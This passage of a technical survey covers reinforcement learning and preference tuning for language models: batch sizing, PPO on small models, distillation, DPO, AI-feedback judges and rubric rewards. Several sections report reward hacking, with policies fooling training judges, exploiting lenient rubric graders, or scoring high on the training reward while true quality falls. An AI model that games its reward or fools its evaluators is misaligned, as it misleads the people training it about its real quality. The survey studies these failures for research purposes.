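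With a small budget, it was best to generate few answers per problem and make many updates. As the budget grew, the best number of answers per problem rose and then levelled off. On the easy problems, it levelled off at 512, and 2,048 answers gave no further benefit. On the hard problems, it levelled off at a lower number, and 512 answers gave a lower final score than fewer answers did. When the training set had 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, the best number stopped rising at 256, and using 512 led to overfitting.

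On easy problems, training with more answers per problem mainly increased the share that the model solved on all four attempts. On hard problems, it increased the share that the model solved at least once in four attempts. Using more answers also spread progress more evenly across problems. At equal compute, training with 8 answers per problem left more problems that the model almost never solved than training with 128 did.

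Hou's team had found little benefit beyond four answers per prompt, but they used a learned reward and a fixed number of updates. In Khatri's runs, raising the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch fixed also had little effect, but *IsoCompute Playbook* covers a much wider range.

A setting chosen in a short run is therefore likely to be too small for a long one, and fitting the trend can help correct for this. But fitting a trend requires stable training, and the recipe that kept training stable depended on how hard the problems were. Combining an entropy bonus with a KL penalty gave the best reward on the easy set but made training unstable on the hard set. The learning rate also had to change with the batch size, so a rate chosen in a small run may not suit a larger batch. Cheng, Xie and colleagues got the best results by scaling the rate with the square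 root of the batch size, so a batch eight times as large used a rate about 2.8 times as high.

### Could the same method work for RLHF?

A pass rate is easy to forecast because it lies between 0 and 1 and the checker stays accurate throughout the run. A reward-model score has neither property, so a team relying on even an accurate forecast of it could keep training after training has become harmful.

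*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this pattern with AI feedback. As training progressed, policies trained with ordinary language-model judges scored higher and higher with the training judge, but eventually scored lower with a stronger judge used only for evaluation. Asking the judge to mark each answer 1 or 0 would cap the average score at 1, but the policy could still approach that cap by fooling the judge.

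Fitting a sigmoid to true quality would not solve the problem, because true quality can fall. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, a sigmoid fitted to the first 20 nats would predict a gain of at least 1.79 at 100 nats, more than twice the true gain.

It would be better to fit the win rate against a fixed set of answers, as judged by people or by a model not used in training. Win rates become less informative near 100%, so converting them to differences in Bradley–Terry score would help. A rise from 88% to 95% then counts as much as one from 73% to 88%. The fitted curve must also be able to fall. One option is to fit quality against KL divergence with Gao's formula, fit KL divergence against compute separately, and combine the two.

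The forecast would be sensitive to small errors. In the earlier example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moved the peak to more than five times the KL divergence, although it raised the gain at 5 nats only from 1.52 to 1.70. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, or 50,000 for a curve with 20 checkpoints. An AI judge could make that many, and people could check a sample at a few checkpoints to see whether its judgments still match theirs.

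Aouad and colleagues fit related curves using the number of preference comparisons, $M$, instead of compute. Here too, different curves fit almost equally well. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The pattern also held approximately when random noise changed about a third of the labels. These fits can help a team decide whether to collect more preferences, but they involved no policy training, so they can't show how long to train or whether training will collapse.

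None of the RLHF studies above fitted a curve of independently judged quality against compute and then extended the run to test the forecast. In the ByteDance runs by Shen and colleagues, a forecast made at step 2,000 would have been valuable if it had predicted the later decline. A sigmoid could not have predicted it, because a rising sigmoid levels off but never falls.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) provides some direct evidence on whether failures in RLHF carry over between model sizes. It tests a method that rewards varied output instead of penalising distance from a reference model. This method was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ with both 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but at $10^{-6}$ the 6.9 billion model over-optimised, much as smaller models had. Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty was stable at $10^{-6}$ at both sizes. The small model therefore correctly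 showed which method was more fragile. It was less reliable for predicting how far the policy could safely move, because the KL divergence used in training varied with model size. An engineer could use the small run to rule out a learning rate, but should measure the KL divergence again on the larger model.

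## Does reinforcement learning work on small language models?

Engineers also tune small models to deploy them, because a model with a few hundred million parameters can run on a phone or an ordinary laptop. Many avoid PPO at this size because it has a reputation for being unstable. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) investigates the causes of instability in five models of 70 to 410 million parameters, roughly the size of the GPT-2 and T5 models in the early tests.

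Each model went through SFT, reward modelling and PPO on three kinds of text: simple children's stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103). PPO ran for 250 steps with 32 continuations per step. All fifteen combinations of model and text took about 16 GPU-hours on two 48 GB GPUs.

### Three failures and their fixes

The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

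$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of rank $r$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million.

SFT produces one such correction, called an adapter. When the team passed it to PPO, some versions of the software marked its weights as not trainable, a fault that isn't specific to small models. The program still generated text and computed a loss without crashing, but the policy never changed. The team fixed this by permanently adding the SFT correction to $W_0$ and attaching a new adapter that starts at zero. An engineer can detect the fault by checking whether the KL divergence from the reference model is still exactly zero after several updates.

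The second failure is numerical. PPO's ratio is the exponential of the difference between two log-probabilities, and in models with fewer than 200 million parameters, BF16 arithmetic could push it above a million in the first few updates. Haque and colleagues switched the whole PPO stage to 32-bit numbers. Rounding the two log-probabilities can't fully explain this failure. Near −10, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding both changes the ratio by at most about 6%, but the log-probabilities must differ by 13.8 to produce a ratio of a million. Larger errors must arise earlier, in the network's calculations or in the updates.

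The third failure is a collapse that begins with errors in the reward model. A few extreme scores produce very large updates, which push the policy towards text that the SFT model would almost never generate. The team rescales the rewards in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then clips them to between −3 and 3. If 31 continuations score 0 and one scores 10, the 10 becomes 5.6 after rescaling and 3 after clipping.

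The program also skips a mini-batch if its average ratio is above 5, and restores the previous weights if an update produces infinite or undefined values. This last safeguard catches only arithmetic failures, so it would miss a policy that has learned to repeat itself but still has finite weights.

To test the fixes, the team trained Pythia-70M on TinyStories in three ways. With the adapter frozen, the reward did not change. When they unfroze the adapter by hand but used no reference model, training failed on the first mini-batch. With all the fixes, training completed 250 steps, but the average reward fell by 0.075, a change well within chance. The fixes prevented a crash but did not make the model any better than the frozen one. Because the team applied several fixes together, the test can't show which ones are necessary.

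### Which runs improved the model?

All fifteen runs with the fixes finished without collapsing. The table gives each model's perplexity after SFT, followed by the change in reward from PPO. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | Stories | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.4: −0.08 | 70.3: −0.19 | 115.1: −0.06 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0: +0.23 | 18.8: −0.19 | 24.4: +0.02 |
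| Pythia-160M | 13.5: +0.24 | 29.4: −0.20 | 53.5: +0.04 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3: +0.72* | 12.7: 0.00 | 16.7: +0.27* |
| Pythia-410M | 6.5: +1.36* | 16.2: −0.26 | 25.4: −1.04* |

Three settings improved significantly and one got significantly worse. Fifteen tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive even if PPO had no effect. After correcting for the number of tests, the weakest gain, for SmolLM2-360M on Wikipedia articles, would no longer be significant, but the other two gains and the decline would be.

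Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO helps a small model when the SFT model is already fluent, with a perplexity below 20, and the reward model can tell good text from bad. All five settings that gained more than 0.2 had a perplexity below 20, but so did three settings that gained nothing, all of which used news articles. The type of text predicts the results at least as well as perplexity does. A rule that predicts gains above 0.2 only on children's stories would be wrong in two of the fifteen cases, compared with three for the perplexity rule.

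The second condition might explain the failures on news, but the team gives no threshold for it, so an engineer could not have checked it in advance. The perplexity threshold of 20 is also hard to apply to other models, because perplexity is averaged per token and models can split the same text into different tokens. A word with a probability of 1 in 400 has a perplexity of 400 if it is a single token, but 20 if the model splits it into two equally likely tokens.

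The rewards are a bigger problem. The team made the rejected texts by damaging good ones, and nobody compared any answers. They cut a passage off in the middle, shuffled its sentences or swapped in the continuation of a different passage. The reward model therefore learned to recognise these kinds of damage, which a fluent model may rarely produce.

The same reward model also scored the results, so a policy that exploited the model's errors would appear to have improved. In all three settings with significant gains, the policy's text overlapped less with the original continuation after PPO. On Wikipedia articles, SmolLM2-360M's score on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, fell from 0.206 to 0.141. A good continuation doesn't have to match the original, so the lower overlap doesn't prove reward hacking, but there is no independent evidence that the text improved.

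The policies may also have avoided collapse partly because they hardly changed. Perplexity shifted by less than 3% in eleven of the fifteen runs. The study shows that PPO can run for 250 steps on models this small without collapsing, but it provides much weaker evidence that PPO is worth running on them.

### Long runs at 1.5 billion parameters

Models of about 1.5 billion parameters have been trained for much longer, though on mathematics with a checker. ProRL, one of the best-known recipes, divides training into eight stages, with scheduled length penalties and resets of the reference model. Its successor, ProRL-V2, continues for another 1,000 steps, and BroRL then samples 512 answers per problem.

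In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked whether small models need this complexity. They ran ordinary GRPO in a single stage with fixed settings, using eight answers per problem, four updates per batch, no KL penalty and a constant learning rate. Their only stabilising measure was to raise the clip's upper limit from the usual 1.2 to 1.28.

JustRL trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned from the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Over 4,380 steps, its average score on nine mathematics tests rose from 37.7% to 54.9%, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2. With the same settings, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B improved from 56.7% to 64.3%. QuestA, which gives the model partial solutions as hints, reached 63.8% from the same starting model. Training did not collapse in either JustRL run.

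He and colleagues estimate that JustRL needed about half the compute of ProRL-V2, with 140 billion tokens compared to 280 billion. These totals assume that every answer reached its maximum permitted length and that ProRL-V2's filtering discarded half of its samples. Without the second assumption, the two totals are about equal, so the evidence that JustRL saves compute is weaker than the evidence for its simplicity.

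Zhang's Qwen3-4B-Base, by contrast, collapsed at around step 300. The difference may come from the starting models. Zhang's had not yet learned to write long solutions, and its answers grew sharply before the collapse. JustRL's first model already wrote long solutions, and its average answer shortened from 7,000 or 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000. The JustRL runs do not show whether the starting model caused the difference, and both began with a model that had learned from a larger one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also started from DeepSeek's distilled model.

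Two additions made JustRL worse. With a penalty on answers close to the length limit, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. With a more lenient checker as well, it levelled off at 45%. Entropy fell to about half its usual level in both runs, which suggests that the policy stopped exploring too early. Both results come from single runs, but they are a reason to test a stabilising measure before assuming that a small model needs it.

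JustRL is simple, but training each model took 32 GPUs about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. A narrower task can take far less compute. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to give more accurate confidence estimates. Training took 20 hours to three days on part of one H100 GPU.

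### Learning from a larger model instead

A team with access to a stronger model can use distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Ordinarily, the student trains on answers the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns what to do after its own mistakes, but it gets much more information about each answer. For a 5,000-token answer, a checker returns a single number, while the teacher provides a probability distribution at each of the 5,000 positions.

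*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on mathematics and programming problems, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. That checkpoint had already been trained on answers from teacher models.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
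| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with a tenth of the compute, but the 1,800 hours cover only the student's training. The teachers had already gone through reinforcement learning, so distillation shifts that work to larger models, which can then teach several students.

The Qwen team also measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. The team thinks this suggests that distillation expands what the model can do. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one more problem solved.

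The saving comes from faster learning, since an update takes about as much compute with distillation as with GRPO. Both need two forward passes and one backward pass per update, according to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), though a larger teacher makes distillation use slightly more compute. In the paper's test of a method that combines the two, a 4-billion-parameter student soon learned the teacher's shorter reasoning, and each step then took less time than with GRPO.

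Distillation can also be unstable. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter student that learned logic puzzles from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student's score rose, collapsed midway and recovered only partly. A modified version avoided the collapse, and the student eventually outscored its teacher, so a student isn't strictly limited to its teacher's score. On AIME 2024, the modified method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 10% to over 41% in 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240.

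Reinforcement learning still seems useful after distillation, because both JustRL models improved well beyond their distilled starting points. For a small model with a suitable teacher, the evidence favours distilling first and adding reinforcement learning if progress stalls.

### How teams tune the small models they release

The Qwen team used distillation for its Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach for small models that also process images. The Qwen3 teachers had trained with rule-based checks, scores from an AI judge and a reward model based on human preferences, so their students probably inherit some preference tuning. Size still limits the result, with Arena-Hard scores of 91.7 for the 14-billion-parameter model, 76.6 for the 4-billion model and 8.5 for the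 0.6-billion model.

DPO is the other common choice. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying it after SFT, with separate preference datasets for an 8-billion-parameter model and a larger one. Using separate datasets fits the earlier finding that DPO works best on data that match the policy. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (2025) reports that DPO with LoRA took about 144 GPU-hours for a 3-billion-parameter model specialised in diagnosing faults. The model answered 45.3% of test questions correctly, against 36.5% for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size, but earlier training on specialist text may account for much of that lead. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade is an exception because its RLHF stage used GRPO with a learned reward.

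Najafi and Fyshe (2025, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*) tested whether DPO is reliable at these sizes. They trained four models on about 73,000 preference pairs, mostly labelled by GPT-4, and compared DPO with their own method, MMPO. Two language models judged each trained model's outputs against those of its SFT version. The table gives the highest win rate at any setting or stage of training.

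| Model size | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 16.3% | 68.1% |
| 360 million | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| 1 billion | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| 8 billion | 64.5% | 63.4% |

DPO made the smallest model much worse than its SFT version. It was also sensitive to $\beta$. At 1 billion parameters with $\beta = 0.01$, its win rate fell from 44.7% to 11.8% over five passes through the data. Najafi and Fyshe usually chose settings by how often the model ranked held-out pairs correctly, and by that measure 0.01 was the best value at every size. How well a small model ranks existing answers is evidently a poor guide to how well it writes new ones.

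MMPO hardly responded to $\beta$, and some algebra explains why. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each plus a constant that depends on the reference model and $\beta$. The loss in the published code is

$$-\log\big(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\big) - \log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

Since $\log\sigma(s_w-s_l) = s_w - \log(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, the two logarithms of the sum cancel and leave $-s_w$. The loss is therefore ordinary SFT on the preferred answers, and neither the rejected answers nor $\beta$ affects the gradient.

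More supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers clearly outperformed DPO at 135 million and 1 billion parameters, while DPO had a small lead at the other two sizes. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that DPO added only marginal gains to strong SFT in a model the size of GPT-2. Any preference method for a small model should therefore have to beat further SFT on the preferred answers.

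Small models can still benefit from DPO when the preference is specific. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) used it to teach models which statements people want a citation for. Agreement with people improved by 11.8% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and fell by 1.6% for one with 70 billion. But Mistral Large improved by about 9%, so the gains did not shrink steadily with size.

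### Does preference tuning cost small models ability?

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and language before and after RLHF. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

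Reinforcement learning may not have been the only cause. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had found a similar pattern using only a prompt that showed the model how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves. Among models fine-tuned on code, the prompt made the small ones perform worse and those with 13 and 52 billion parameters perform better. The assistant format may have confused the small models.

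Small models now usually learn that format through SFT or distillation before preference tuning, whereas Bai and colleagues had no separate SFT stage. Current small models are also pretrained on much more data, such as 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen3 family. Both changes should reduce the performance drop that Bai's team observed.

Preference training can still weaken a model's other abilities. Nemotron-Cascade became much worse at following exact instructions after RLHF, until later training restored the skill. In Najafi and Fyshe's experiments with a 360-million-parameter model, the DPO run with the highest win rate, 71.8%, averaged 35.0% on ten tests of general ability. A milder DPO run averaged 36.6% and still won 57.1% of comparisons. At 8 billion parameters, accepting a win rate only half a point lower kept general ability 1.8 points higher.

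Reinforcement learning can also make larger models worse at some tasks. The final stage of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B raised its Arena-Hard score from 89.4 to 93.8 but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 67.2 to 65.7. The Qwen team accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

How far training changes the policy also matters. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that models lost more ability as the reward rose. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between reward and ability among the remedies it compared. Averaging needs no further training, so a team with a single GPU can test several mixtures of the two sets of weights.

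None of the newer studies repeats Bai's comparison across a current family of models, from under 1 billion parameters to more than 50 billion. Preference tuning may now preserve ability in much smaller models than it did in 2022, but the size at which the loss of ability becomes negligible is unknown.

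## Does AI feedback carry over to newer and smaller models?

In many experiments on small models, including Najafi and Fyshe's, a language model judge produced most of the preference labels. Such labels are cheap, but the judge makes errors, and how much harm those errors do depends partly on how the team uses the judge.

### Four ways to use a judge

Lambert recounts that AI feedback began with comparisons of two answers and later expanded to direct scores and written rubrics. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) prompted a judge model to choose the better of two answers and recorded the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2". A judge may favour an answer because of its position, so they repeated the comparison with the order reversed and averaged each answer's two probabilities. An answer that gets 80% in one order and 60% in the other is labelled 70%. They then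 trained a reward model on these labels.

With direct scoring, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Lee's team averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned it, so a judge that gives 7 and 8 equal chances of 50% produces a score of 7.5. Weighting also makes ties less likely, which is useful because a group of equal rewards provides no training signal for GRPO. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures both a judge's accuracy and how often it gives two answers the same reward.

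Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also changes the fine-tuning data. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The model then goes through SFT on the rewritten answers. Next, a judge uses the principles to choose the better answer from each pair of new answers, and a reward model learns from these choices. In the original version, people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

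*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how that version kept the judge's probabilities between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 60% corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, and 99% to a difference of 4.6. The limit therefore keeps the reward model from learning very large score differences from an overconfident judge.

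A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight $w_k$. The judge marks each criterion as met ($s_k=1$) or not ($s_k=0$), and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third scores 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion, such as matching the known answer.

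| Form of feedback | When the judge runs | Main added cost | Main added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Before reinforcement learning | Labelling pairs and training a reward model | The reward model's own errors, which can grow as the policy changes |
| Direct scores | On every sampled answer | Judge calls throughout training | Ties, and qualities the judge overrates |
| Constitutional AI | Before reinforcement learning | Critiques and revisions, then labels | Faults in the revisions, which SFT copies |
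| Rubrics | On every sampled answer | Writing criteria, then judge calls | Criteria wrongly marked as met, or missing from the list |

Labelling 100,000 pairs in both orders takes 200,000 judge calls. Scoring 512 answers at each of 1,000 training steps takes 512,000 calls, and every new run takes another 512,000. Teams therefore often choose a judge that costs less per call for direct scores and rubrics, even though its errors directly affect the reward.

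### A judge in place of people

Lee and colleagues tuned PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, using REINFORCE with a learned value model as the baseline. They trained one reward model on people's labels and another on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. People then judged the policies' answers.

| Measure | SFT | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to SFT's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to SFT's | – | 64% | 63% |
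| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people liked RLAIF and RLHF about equally, preferring RLAIF 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. RLAIF's lead on harmlessness was statistically significant. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

On summaries, the AI judge agreed with people 78.0% of the time when it was PaLM 2 L, 73.8% when it was PaLM 2 S and 62.7% when it was PaLM 2 XS. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an estimate that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison favours the judge, because the team tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

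Even PaLM 2 XS was a useful judge. A policy trained on its labels beat SFT in 68% of comparisons, which was not significantly below the 71% with PaLM 2 L's labels. Such an inaccurate judge may work because its mistakes are random. If people choose an answer 90% of the time and a judge reverses their choices at random 30% of the time, that answer still gets 66% of the labels. With enough pairs, a reward model can learn to rank the answers correctly, although the gap between their scores will be too small. More labels would not correct a consistent error, such as a preference for long answers.

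People preferred summaries from a policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's direct scores 60% of the time over summaries from a policy trained with a reward model built on its labels. In helpful dialogue, the same checkpoint served as both judge and starting policy, and the trained policy beat the starting policy in 66% of comparisons. RLAIF can therefore improve a small model without a larger judge, at least on these tasks.

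### How much of the gain comes from a stronger judge?

Many open models at the time were fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers and then trained on GPT-4's preferences. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the preference stage was only making up for fine-tuning data from the weaker model. They tested several base models, including Llama, Mistral and the larger Mixtral, on instructions from ShareGPT, a dataset with answers from GPT-3.5.

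The AI-feedback version first fine-tuned each model on 10% of the GPT-3.5 answers. For the remaining prompts, GPT-4 chose between GPT-3.5's answer and the fine-tuned model's, and DPO then trained the fine-tuned model on these choices. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges answers to 805 instructions, the win rate was usually more than 10 points higher than with SFT on all the GPT-3.5 answers, though the gain was much smaller for Llama 7B.

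The control was SFT on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, with no preference stage. It matched or beat the AI-feedback version for every base model. When the AI-feedback version also used GPT-4's answers, the preference stage added little or nothing to SFT. The pattern was the same with Claude as both teacher and judge.

A simulation with 100 possible answers suggests why. The model's own answers were typically around the 40th percentile in quality and the teacher's around the 80th. The better of two answers from the model was rarely as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher worked better.

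The test set-up could have favoured either training method. GPT-4 judged responses both in training and in the final evaluation, and no people judged the results. This should help a model trained on GPT-4's preferences, but GPT-4 may also favour text that resembles its own, which would help a model trained on its answers.

The study's use of DPO on fixed pairs is a more important limitation. Earlier comparisons found that training on fresh answers often works better, so the study is stronger evidence against that pipeline than against online reinforcement learning. A stronger judge also can't explain Lee's dialogue result, because the judge there was the starting policy.

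Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback, because people may write hurried answers but recognise better ones when they compare them. Human preferences can therefore add information that the written examples lack. The researchers also expect AI feedback to work better when some of the sampled answers are better than the teacher's.

The study therefore supports the earlier advice to distil first when a stronger model is available. The argument against AI feedback is weaker for a model that is already among the strongest, because there may be no stronger model to distil from.

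The study also shows that models of the same size can respond very differently to AI feedback. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it learned from preferences about its own answers, and 68.5% when it learned from preferences about Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. The base model affected the win rate far more than which model's answers were used, so a poor result on an older small model may not apply to a newer one.

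### Constitutional AI on smaller models

The original constitutional AI experiments used a model with about 52 billion parameters. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the process with Llama 3-8B. The model first learned to follow instructions, then criticised and revised its own answers to harmful requests, producing about 10,000 training examples. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, and Zhang used 5,000 of these comparisons for further training with DPO instead of the original PPO.

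On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. The score on MT-Bench, the conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by 1.00, compared with 0.22 in the first. Both comparisons are with the model before any constitutional training, so they don't separate the effect of the revisions from that of DPO.

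The final model sometimes kept repeating polite closing sentences. Zhang calls this model collapse but traces it to repeated emojis in the revised answers, which the model had learned to imitate during SFT. The repetition is therefore poor evidence that the preference stage was unstable, and a different optimiser would not remove the repeated emojis from the data.

Zhang also suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The experiment had no larger model for comparison, and GPT-4o rather than Llama chose the preferred answers. Removing the repeated text and training the same model again could test the data explanation.

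Kundu and colleagues studied the effect of reward model size. They replaced detailed rules with the broad principle of doing what is best for humanity, worded nine ways. A 175-billion-parameter judge model used these wordings to label pairs of answers, and reward models of 6.4 to 175 billion parameters were trained on the labels. They then tested whether each reward model scored a harmless answer above a risky one, such as one that expressed a desire for power or survival.

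The average performance of reward models trained on the broad principle jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters, and Kundu's team concluded that the principle seemed effective only at the larger size. But reward models trained on specific rules for these traits showed a similar jump, and smaller reward models trained on the broad principle detected ordinary harmful answers fairly well. The result suggests that small reward models may be unreliable on subtle questions. It doesn't show that small policies can't learn from AI feedback, because all the policies had 175 billion parameters.

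During reinforcement learning, a policy trained only on the broad principle performed best after about 250 steps, then became evasive and less helpful. A separate harmfulness score kept improving because evasive answers are usually harmless. Another policy, whose reward model also learned from human helpfulness labels, avoided this problem. The missing labels explain the failure better than model size or the choice of optimiser.

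Small reward models can be more useful when each one scores a single quality. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate reward models for qualities such as factuality and conciseness, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. PPO then optimised a combination of their scores. This beat ordinary RLAIF with a single reward model for policies from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7B, but the advantage shrank with larger models.

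People rated Llama-2-7B trained with GPT-2-medium reward models about equal to Llama-2-7B trained by ordinary RLAIF with a Llama-sized reward model, which has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2-medium. Small reward models may therefore work well if each has a simple enough task, but combining their scores doesn't help with a quality that none of them measures.

### Rubrics and generative rewards in current models

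Developers of current models often combine several kinds of reward. The Qwen team did this, so Qwen3-32B's gain on Arena-Hard can't be credited to AI feedback alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

ByteDance's experiments suggested that a generative reward model (a language model acting as judge) is more reliable when it can check an answer against a known solution. Open-ended questions often have no such solution, so researchers give the judge a rubric describing what to look for.

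Rubric rewards can produce real gains on the task they cover. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded with rubrics, rose from 42.8 to 47.4. Its Arena-Hard score barely changed, and a writing score fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

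A cheap judge can stop being useful before training ends. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges used to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models 82.9% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92.1% of the time. At regular intervals, the team measured how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge all three panel models rejected.

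With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or just mentioned the right topic. The policy trained with it peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

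The weak judge's errors carried over from the small policy to the larger ones. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of rejected credits on medical questions again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The team trained with only one random seed per setting, but the same pattern at three sizes makes chance a less likely explanation.

Even an accurate judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including particular content, and less than 9% was for verified correctness or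 avoiding a fault.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained smaller and newer policies, Qwen3 models, with GRPO. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check progress on separate test questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores in percent. "Late" means the average from step 400 to step 600.

| Policy size | Medical peak | Medical late | Share of peak lost | Science peak | Science late | Share of peak lost |
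|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 10% | 67.5 | 50.4 | 25% |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 17% | 63.2 | 41.6 | 34% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18% | 50.3 | 34.4 | 32% |

All three policies ended the run below their peak scores. The two smaller ones lost a larger share of their peak than the 8-billion-parameter policy did, but the share lost did not clearly keep growing below 4 billion parameters. A team tuning any of them could get a better result by stopping earlier, but could not have used the training reward to decide when to stop.

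### Can a biased judge make training look steady?

Wang, Hao and colleagues model a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. Noise can change an answer's score each time it is judged, while a bias consistently raises the scores of answers with a feature such as self-praise. Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces the noise but not the bias.

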